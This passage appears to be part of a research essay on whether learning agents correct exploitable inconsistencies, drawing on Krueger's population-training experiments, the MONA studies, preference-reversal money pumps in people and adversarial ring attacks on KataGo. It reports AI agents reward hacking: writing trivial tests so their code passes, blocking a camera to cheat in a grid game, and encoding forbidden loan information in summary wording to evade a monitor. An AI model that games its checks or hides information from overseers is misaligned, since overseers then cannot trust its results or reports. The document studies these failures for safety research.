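Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on rewards, can avoid the problem because it credits actions for their later effects. In one common version, a critic learns to estimate total future reward, and the rest of the agent learns to take actions that raise the estimate. If an action brings a reward of -0.1 and the estimate then rises by 1, the action gets a credit of 0.9. But the critic can credit an action only for effects it has learned to predict.

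Demski makes another exception for a network that develops its own optimizer, a part that plans toward a goal. Such a part can both make the sacrifice and receive the gain, and other parts may lack the information to exploit its plan. Otherwise, any attractor around full agency would have to overcome rivals' tendency to share the gain.

### An argument withdrawn

Ofer, a commenter, thought this argument would not apply to evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms score a population of models, copy the best ones and make small random changes to the copies. In one of Ofer's examples, no model can beat chance in the first round, but a model with a large value for one parameter makes the second round more predictable. Ofer argued that models with the large value would then do better in the second round and so spread.

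Demski asked why they would do better than the rest of the population, since every model would benefit from the easier second round. Ofer agreed that the example was wrong and added a note to an earlier comment on *Partial Agency* saying that its argument seemed incorrect too.

The example fails because the models share an environment. If each model's first answer had affected only its own second round, the models with the large value would have done better and spread.

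### Playing against one's past self

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike ran experiments on a case of this kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), which studies systems that can improve their scores by changing the data they will face later. For instance, a news recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its users like or by driving away the users who are hard to predict. The team wanted to know when a system that should ignore the second method would start using it.

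In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did last time:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. The designers wanted a myopic agent that would ignore the later gain and defect. When they trained agents only on the immediate reward, the agents almost always defected.

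The team then added population-based training, which developers use to tune learning systems. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner had its own environment and still updated itself only on immediate reward. But with large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often learned to cooperate, because the replacement step selected for a channel that their own updates ignored.

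Scoring agents over a longer period explains part of this. When the team used a different outer loop that summed rewards across rounds, agents learned to cooperate only if the sum covered more than one round. But population-based training could produce cooperation even when it replaced learners after every round and used only the latest reward.

Krueger and colleagues explain this with five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector gets 0.5 while the others get 0, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. In the next round the copy gets 0.5, because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector gets −0.5. A round later both defectors get −0.5, less than the cooperators, and the outer loop starts to remove them. An agent's latest reward includes the effects of its previous move, so a process that selects agents on one round's rewards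 can still favour those that have been cooperating.

The same thing can happen without a population. The team tested a simple learner that estimates the average reward for each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. Because it tends to repeat its last action, it usually cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. This can make cooperating look as good as defecting. In 10 of 30 runs the learner ended up cooperating most of the time, though only from starting conditions the team had chosen to make this possible. It behaved rather like an agent that treats its present choice as evidence of its previous one, although it only averaged its rewards.

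The team also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which makes learners share the gains. Each learner moves to a different copy of the environment after every step, so the next learner to arrive benefits from its cooperation. Demski described this situation to Ofer, and the result matched Demski's argument. Cooperation fell to nearly the level seen without the outer loop, although it still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time with only ten learners and replacement after every round.

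The results were less clear-cut in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article made them more interested in that topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. The team ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, selecting for accuracy. Recommenders in the selected populations became accurate sooner and changed the users' interests and the mix of users more. Accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because above 60 per cent accuracy they caused more change than unselected recommenders that were equally accurate. Context swapping didn't help here. The copies of the service drifted apart, so the best recommendations in one may have been poor in another.

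### Keeping the scored period short

Designers can decide how much of the future a score covers. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the span of time over which training actively punishes a model for not optimizing. If training lasts from January 1 to July 1, this span can't be longer than six months, and it may be much shorter. A model can still acquire goals that extend beyond this span. For example, a model that wants as many gold coins as possible over all time may do very well in training that counts the coins it collects in ten minutes.

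Some recent training extends over several attempts at the same task. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), language models have a record of their earlier attempts each time they try again. If a score covers all the attempts together, an experiment that ruins the first attempt can still raise the total by improving later ones.

Other researchers shorten the span to keep an agent from using a channel. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) aims to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. It focuses on hacks that take several steps, with an early step setting up a later reward. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, gives each action credit only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be. The agent can still learn to make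 sensible preparations, but only if the overseer can see how they would help.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. The overseer scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the code also counted as credit for the tests, and the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that it hadn't seen. MONA used the same feedback and differed only in not counting the reward for the code as credit for the tests. The model trained with it had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The team repeated the experiment with ten random seeds for each method.

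In a small grid game, an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box, push in the other, and then push in the blocking box too. With a training horizon of one step and an overseer whose judgment was accurate, the agent pushed in a single box, as intended. With a long enough horizon, it learned to block the camera. When the overseer's judgment was unreliable, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons it still did so without cheating.

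*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for a neural network playing this game, taken from data the original team released. Under ordinary training, the network blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5 per cent of games. Under MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9 per cent of games. Heath then replaced the original overseer, which had exact knowledge of the game, with one that had to learn from examples. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may not have learned enough to cheat.

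The overseer can also cause training to reward the ignored channel again. In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model had to summarize a loan application without revealing a piece of personal information, then accept or reject the loan based on the summary. It learned to pass the information on through the summary's wording under ordinary training, but not under MONA. When the team instead based approval on the decision a frozen copy of a model made after reading the summary, the hidden messages returned. Training still optimized only one step ahead, but the score for that step now depended on what would happen later.

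MONA doesn't rule out every multi-step hack, since an agent may stumble on a first step that also looks good in the short term. Looking further ahead doesn't always help an agent, either. The team constructs a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 in total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. An agent that looked ahead to the end would do at least as well as either. So an agent that starts to use part of a channel can do worse than one that ignores it completely.

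Because it leaves a channel unused, an agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, and it probably couldn't discover a brilliant plan that its overseer didn't understand. The team doesn't recommend the method for current systems. Competition between developers could discourage its use if customers judge systems by measured results. Even a developer who used it might undo some of its effect by training many agents and keeping the one with the highest total reward. This selection would be an outer loop like the one that led Krueger's agents to cooperate.

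### When the loss counts toward the score

None of these agents was losing money to an exploiter. Exploitation pushes an agent to change only if the loss lowers a score that affects how the agent develops. The purchasing program can overpay forever without lowering its score, because its owner pays every bill and its trainers grade it only on delivery times.

Suppose instead that the loss does count, and that training scores the halving agent on its total from the trader's two swaps. As before, the agent ends up with 8 if it accepts both, 10 if it refuses both, and 14 if it accepts the first and keeps the 15. If it tries only the first two policies during training, it will learn to refuse both swaps. That ends the exploitation, but the agent would have ended up with 14 if it had given later payoffs their full value. As *The Credit Assignment Problem* points out, an agent that is learning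 to act gets feedback only on what it did. The loss shows that accepting both swaps was a bad policy, but not which policy is best.

Even when training finds a policy with the highest possible score, the agent may have learned very little about the channel. For example, the purchasing program's yearly budget covers either 10 orders from a fast supplier at 40 each or 40 orders from a slower one at 10 each. If the program gets a point for each order it fills, training will favour the slower supplier. But the program could get 40 points either by comparing prices or by never using that particular fast supplier. Both rules always score the same in training, so the score doesn't favour learning one over the other. If a new supplier then offers fast delivery for 40, a program that compares prices still fills 40 orders, while one that avoids only the old supplier may fill 10.

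If training scored each order separately, it might not teach even the narrow rule. The program would get full marks for its first ten fast deliveries and fail on the eleventh, when the money had run out. Training would then penalize what the program did on the eleventh order, which might have been to try the cheap supplier.

A penalty for one detected trick may also fail to stop other versions of it. In the loan experiment, a monitor penalized any mention of the forbidden information. Agents trained in the ordinary way almost never triggered it, yet they still passed the information on and used it. The penalty probably didn't teach them to hide it, because agents also used hidden signals in one run where the team accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded open mentions. The team thinks the model already tended not to mention such information before training.

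Agents may also fail to learn a profitable use of a channel even when the score covers all of it. Farquhar and colleagues had two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each was willing to pay more than the other in exactly half of them, so they could have taken turns winning at a penny. When training covered the whole series, the agents sometimes tried schemes like this and their rewards jumped, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits. Agents that learned from one auction at a time also ended up bidding to their limits. The team suspects a problem with the training setup, so this is weak evidence about what selection can do. Still, boards that vote in circles also survive competition, so an incentive to use a channel doesn't guarantee that agents will use it.

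### Learning from extortion

In one recent experiment, exploitation helped change how agents played. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to play 100-round games of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Half of an agent's games were against another learning agent and half were against randomly chosen fixed strategies. The agents were not told whom they were playing and had to work it out from the opponent's moves.

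The team first trained an agent only against fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply. Like the driver in Chicken who takes the other's habits as given, it did not learn to influence its opponents. The team then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means drawing the other player into cooperating while keeping the larger share of the reward. Meulemans and colleagues had found something similar in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), where the strategies that agents learned for influencing simpler learners closely matched known extortion strategies.

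The frozen agent kept losing because its losses no longer affected its training. When the team instead trained two extortionists against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more as training went on. The full mixture of opponents also produced cooperation across ten random seeds.

This result fits the case for full optimization better than a learned refusal would. The agents stopped responding to extortion, and they also learned to use the effect of their own moves on the other player's responses, which is the channel that the driver in Chicken ignores. They could learn this because the score covered all 100 rounds, so an agent got credit when an early move brought a better response later.

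But exploitation had this effect only under certain conditions. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed strategies, or told the agents whom they were playing, the agents ended up defecting against each other. According to the team, these agents didn't need to learn to adapt during a game, so an extortionist had nothing to exploit.

The agents also learned to use only part of the channel. A player's moves affect how its opponent plays for the rest of the game, what the opponent learns from the game, and how it plays in later ones. In the simpler of the team's two training methods, each agent treats the other as part of its environment and tries to maximize its reward in the current game, so it gets no credit for making its opponent easier to play against next time.

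## How far repairs spread in experiments on people and AI systems

An agent that stops losing money after being exploited may have corrected a single answer, or it may have become more consistent in general. We can tell which only by testing it on choices that nobody has exploited. Economists have run money pumps on people since the 1980s, using an inconsistency called *preference reversal*.

### Preferring one bet and pricing the other higher

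In *Preference Reversal*, Braga (2003) reviews the experiments. Subjects typically see pairs of bets such as these two, each worth about $3.85 on average. The safe bet has 35 chances in 36 of winning $4, and otherwise loses $1. The long shot has 11 chances in 36 of winning $16, and otherwise loses $1.50.

In experiments, many people who choose to play a safe bet over a long shot still set a higher minimum price for selling the long shot. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported this in 1971. In one of their experiments, 42.5 per cent of responses followed this pattern, and only 3.1 per cent showed the opposite one. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that when people name a price, they start from the prize and don't adjust enough for the small chance of winning it.

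Suppose a subject picks a safe bet over a long shot but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $5. An experimenter can sell the subject the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for $3. The subject has lost $2 and holds neither bet. Someone who answers this way treats each question separately and ignores how another person could use the answers together.

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien tried this on real subjects in 1985. Each subject chose between the bets in six pairs, priced all twelve bets, and then did the whole set of tasks again. For one group, the experimenters ran a round of trades after the first set on every pair where the answers conflicted. They hadn't told subjects about the money pump, only that they might have to make any trade their answers implied. The other group faced no such trades. Braga gives these averages:

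| Group | Reversals per subject, first set | Second set | Gap between the two prices, first set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Not exploited | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

The exploited group improved more, but it started worse, before it had lost anything, and both groups ended with about the same number of reversals. Some of its improvement may therefore have been a return to a normal level. The money at risk is better evidence that the losses mattered. The amount an exploiter could take from an average subject, roughly the number of reversals times the size of the gap, fell from about $7.90 to $2.80 in the exploited group and from about $9.10 to $5.70 in the other.

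The exploited subjects were still inconsistent on more than a quarter of the pairs. Because they only repeated the same tasks, the experiment can't show whether they would have done better with bets they hadn't seen.

### Eighty-three people and three pairs of bets

Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu ran a purer version in 1990, which Braga also describes. Their 83 subjects saw three pairs of bets. For each pair, they said which bet they preferred and named a fair price for each. If the answers conflicted, the subject went through a round of losing trades and answered again, repeating this until the answers agreed, and then moved on to the next pair.

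On the first pair, 29 subjects gave conflicting answers. They needed 1.7 rounds of losses on average to stop. The later pairs show how much of the lesson they kept:

| Pair | Already exploited on an earlier pair | Of these, inconsistent | Not yet exploited | Of these, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | – | 83 | 29 (35%) |
| Second | 29 | 5 (17%) | 54 | 11 (20%) |
| Third | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 43 | 6 (14%) |

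By the third pair, only one of the 40 people who had lost money was still exploitable. The comparison probably understates what they had learned, since these people had shown they were prone to the mistake. The repair had spread to bets on which nobody had yet exploited them.

But subjects would produce the same result if they followed a simple rule of naming a higher price for whichever bet they said they preferred. They had no chance of playing the bets, so they could follow this rule without thinking about what either bet was worth to them. Braga concludes that their preferences about the bets were irrelevant.

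The rule also ensures consistency only within each pair. Someone following it could price A at $4 and B at $3 in one pair, B at $4 and C at $3 in the next, and C at $4 and A at $3 in the last. Each pair would pass the experimenters' check, but a trader who compared prices across pairs could still buy A for $3 and sell it back for $4. Chu and Chu checked only within pairs, so we can't tell how many of their subjects had become consistent across them.

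### From money pumps to grizzly bears

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested whether exposing people to market-like discipline in one setting would make their choices more consistent in another, where inconsistency was not penalized. Some of the choices in the second setting were hypothetical, and some of the lotteries offered experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became more consistent in both settings.

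This is better evidence of a general repair than Chu and Chu's, because subjects had no losses to avoid in the new setting. They could still have been following the same rule about prices out of habit, and how they changed their answers gives some indication of whether they were. A money pump shows that a choice conflicts with two prices, but not which of them is wrong. Cherry and colleagues found that people stopped reversing by lowering the values they stated, mainly for the long shot.

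Most reversals seem to occur because subjects price the long shot too high relative to their choices. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman examined 620 reversals by also asking subjects to choose between each bet and a fixed sum of money. According to Braga, only 10 per cent of the reversals involved circular choices. In about 65 per cent, subjects priced the long shot above the fixed sum but then chose the sum over the long shot. In another 18 per cent, they did this and also priced the safe bet too low for their choices. So a subject who lowers the price of the long shot is usually changing the answer that fits worst with the others.

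*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports two further findings from Cherry and Shogren (2007). People also lowered the prices they put on lotteries with unlikely prizes when they saw each lottery alone, with no second bet to compare. People who had only heard about money pumps through made-up examples changed in much the same ways as people who had lost real money.

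The first finding could be a sign of a deep repair or just of caution. A lower asking price isn't always better for the seller. Someone who would rather keep a lottery ticket than take $3.50 for it, but has learned to ask only $3, will sell it for $3.20 and be worse off by their own standards. The second finding suggests that the loss matters mainly as information, as it did for the purchasing program that lacked the information that its spending would use up its budget.

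People who are consistent in one setting aren't always consistent in another. In 1994 the economist Peter Bohm asked finance students and bank employees to choose between two payments, 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months or 1,200 in fifteen, and to put a price on each. When the payments were hypothetical, between 62 and 81 per cent of those who chose the earlier payment put a higher price on the later one. In a group of 32 students bidding real money, 15 per cent did. If a financial education had made these people consistent in general, we would expect their hypothetical answers to be consistent too. The spillovers that Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found may depend on a recent lesson about a very similar task.

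### Fewer reversals without better preferences

Outside the laboratory, people seldom meet anyone who openly runs a money pump on them. Loomes and colleagues point out that the nearest thing is a confidence trick, and that people probably protect themselves with simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email. These habits are also narrow patches. But people do have long experience of ordinary markets, where misjudging a price can cost them money even when no one is running a money pump on them.

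In 1996 James Cox and David Grether had subjects sell the same bets in repeated auctions. In each auction, the person who asked the lowest price sold the bet and received the second-lowest price. The others played it. Of the 60 choices made for real money, 27 showed the usual reversal when compared with prices from the first auction, and 2 showed the opposite one. Compared with prices from the fifth auction, 10 showed the usual reversal and 8 the opposite one. We calculated these counts from the percentages Braga reports.

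Inconsistencies fell from 29 to 18 without a money pump, so something other than exploitation can reduce them. But the opposite reversal became four times as common, which is strange if subjects were discovering what they really wanted.

In a possible explanation that Loomes and colleagues call *shaping*, people move their asking prices toward the last price they saw. Suppose five people ask $2, $3, $5, $6 and $8 for a long shot. The auction price is $3, well below the middle asking price of $5, so their asking prices will tend to drop. Safe bets leave less room for disagreement, so their prices will move less. The usual reversals would then become rarer even though nobody had corrected a mistake.

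They also explain why a market would correct only some mistakes. Suppose a bet is worth $3 to a buyer who bids $5 in an auction where all winners pay the same price. If that price is $4, she pays too much. If it is $2, she would have bought the bet even with a bid of $3, and if it is $6, she doesn't buy. So she has a reason to lower her bid only if the price falls between $3 and $5, and she may keep overbidding as long as it costs her nothing.

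In their own experiment, which controlled for shaping, repeated markets reduced people's tendency to demand more for selling something than they would pay to buy it, but did not reduce preference reversals. Loomes and colleagues cite similarly mixed results from sports-card dealers. The most experienced traders showed the smallest gap between buying and selling prices. Professional dealers still valued a bundle less when items were added to it, so experience can evidently reduce one inconsistency without removing others.

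Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, tested two ways in which repeated auctions might change people's bids. They found little evidence that people follow earlier prices, but strong evidence that people lower their bids after a bad outcome. The usual reversals disappeared with just enough experience, but as the auctions continued, the opposite reversal replaced them.

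This seriously weakens the case for treating a fall in reversals as evidence of a general repair. Long shots usually lose, so people who keep playing them keep lowering the prices they put on them. They may look consistent for a while, but only because their prices are passing through the right range on the way down. If the experiment had stopped then, it would have appeared to show that markets make people rational. An exploiter could profit from either kind of reversal by changing which bet to sell first.

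Another weakness of counting reversals is that the count includes accidental errors as well as inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone always prefers the safe bet but gives the wrong answer by accident 20 per cent of the time, both when choosing and when pricing. Their answers conflict whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of the time. If they become more careful and make mistakes only 10 per cent of the time, the figure falls to 18 per cent. Their preferences were consistent throughout, and an exploiter would have been profiting from their mistakes.

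In *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2013) used a model of this kind to separate random slips from systematic inconsistency. In one experiment the bets were purely hypothetical, and 41 per cent of subjects' answers conflicted. In another the experimenters played the bets out, without paying anyone according to the results, and 39 per cent conflicted. However, the pattern of answers changed. With hypothetical bets, the share of answers favouring the safe bet was 28 percentage points higher when subjects chose than when they priced. With played-out bets the difference was 11 points, small enough for stable preferences and random mistakes to explain.

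People can therefore become more coherent while remaining almost as easy to exploit. They can also become harder to exploit without any gain in coherence. The arbitrage experiments mostly measured how easily people could be exploited. Chu and Chu's subjects learned to avoid a money pump and applied the lesson to new bets, but it is much less clear whether their preferences improved.

### Go programs that lose to weak players

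Researchers have studied the same question in AI systems that play the board game Go. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human, yet other programs have learned to beat them with strategies that are otherwise poor. In the best-known attack, the attacker gets the program to form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then captures the ring. The program doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. Human amateurs can learn to use this attack too.

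This weakness is a blind spot in skill, not an ignored channel. The program plays to win and takes its opponent's possible replies into account, but it misjudges whether the ring is safe. Its training also counts every defeat in full, so uncounted losses don't explain the weakness. If repairs spread easily anywhere, we might expect them to spread here. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose Go partly for this reason. An attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and a program doesn't have to play worse against ordinary opponents to defend itself.

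The original attack won 97 per cent of games against a 2022 version of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), the study that introduced the attack, found that this gradually made KataGo immune to the original attacker, but that the attacker started winning again after a little more training against the repaired program.

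Tseng and colleagues tested later versions that had been through more than twice as much of this training. A version from December 2023 never lost to the original attacker. After further training that used 8 per cent of the computing power spent on the defence, the attacker won 92 per cent of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. Another attacker won 91 per cent of games with a trick unrelated to rings, which got the program to give away two stones for no reason. This trick worked less well when the program searched further ahead.

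KataGo's developer added positions from the new attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which made a larger, longer ring. This attacker beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56 per cent of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 lines of play before each move, though about 64 are enough for superhuman play.

The developer's patches may have been too small, so Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which a program learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the improved program. In each round, 18 per cent of the program's training games were against the attacker. The final program beat all the attackers it had trained against, losing only a few per cent of games. But a new attacker beat it 81 per cent of the time by capturing a ring. This attacker had never played any of the intermediate versions, and its training used less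 than 5 per cent as much computing power as the defence.

The attackers in these nine rounds had all used rings, but they varied the ring's size and position and the arrangement of stones inside it. People find these differences minor, and no version is much harder to defend against than another. The program seems to have learned each arrangement more or less separately, and the attackers kept finding ways around what it had learned, as the inventive trader did with the halving agent.

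The repairs did spread a little. When the final program searched further ahead, attackers needed considerably more computing power to beat it than to beat the unrepaired one. The early study also found that a retrained KataGo took more computing power to attack, and suggested that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks impractical. That might be enough for an agent that only needs to deter exploiters with small budgets.

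Unlike most exploiters, these attackers could also play as often as they liked against a frozen copy of the program and look up how it would respond to any position. A trader who had to find weaknesses by dealing with a real customer would learn more slowly, and the customer could be learning too. The results therefore show that unexploited weaknesses remained after the repair, but not how quickly an ordinary opponent would have found them.

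Tseng and colleagues tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small neighbouring patches. They trained a professional-level program with a different design, a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that too. They now suspect that self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself, is the cause. Its opponents all share its blind spots, so the program may settle on a way of judging groups of stones that works in nearly every game but fails badly on rings.

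A person can explain the idea of the ring to a novice, who can then recognise it in many forms. The subjects who avoided money pumps after hearing about made-up examples had a similar advantage. The Go programs learned only from positions and results, and didn't pick up the general idea even from many examples.
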